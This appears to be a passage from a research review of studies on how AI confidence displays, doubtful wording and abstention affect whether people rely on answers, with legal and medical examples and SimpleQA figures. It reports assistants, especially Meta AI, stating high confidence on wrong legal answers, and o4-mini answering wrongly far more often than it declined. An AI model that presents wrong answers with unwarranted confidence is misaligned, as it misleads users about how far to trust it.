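The scores for each step had a more worrying effect, as people checked less while also becoming less confident in their own answers. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. The researchers suggest that the display seemed clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere.

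Like Sun and colleagues, Villavicencio and colleagues did not select the uncertainty estimates for quality, because they wanted them to reflect current practice, including confident wrong answers. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the study compares complete designs and can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

In at least one experiment, people made better decisions when answers expressed doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 participants medical questions and answers from a fictional search engine. When the answers used first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and their own final answers were more accurate. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. This is the best evidence here that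 telling people about uncertainty can help, but the experiment tested wording, not a trained confidence score.

### Choosing words and formats

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, compared with 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for the nearly synonymous "I'm pretty certain it's". Chance may explain part of the gap between those last two, because every percentage is a multiple of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Still, a developer who turns percentages into phrases should test how readers interpret them.

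Listing several possible answers is another way to express doubt and seems natural for medical diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians in radiology who received a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.0 points worse to 9.0 points better, so the study doesn't establish a benefit. The study also tested the format of the advice, not its stated confidence.

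### Confident errors in law

Showing confidence is of little use if the errors look as certain as the right answers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three assistants on 60 legal cases and counted the errors they made with high confidence:

| Assistant | Right answers | Errors | High-confidence errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

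A lawyer who checked only the answers given without high confidence would have missed more than half of the errors from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and every error from Meta AI. The numbers are small, but Meta AI's confidence did not help find its mistakes in this test.

The same study surveyed 380 law students about how they verify AI answers. Those who had repeatedly come across invented case citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Seeing invented citations may have taught students to check, but students who check more are also more likely to discover them. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it didn't measure whether anyone made better legal decisions.

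### What developers report, and what happens in use

How often a released model declines to answer matters as much as its accuracy, and developers can report it. In a 2025 post about Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%.

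o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions, compared with −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini. GPT-5-thinking-mini's caution removed most of the net harm, but a user would still have done slightly better to ignore both models. These figures cover one test of short factual questions, and they don't show whether either model's stated percentages are accurate. They are also a year old, so they are weak evidence about models released in 2026.

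None of the studies described here tracked a trained confidence score in everyday use and counted harmful errors with and without it. Records of real conversations can't easily fill this gap because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, they include what users write next but omit most of their beliefs and later decisions. A hospital could get stronger evidence by showing the score to a randomly chosen half of its staff and comparing how many errors reach patients in each group.
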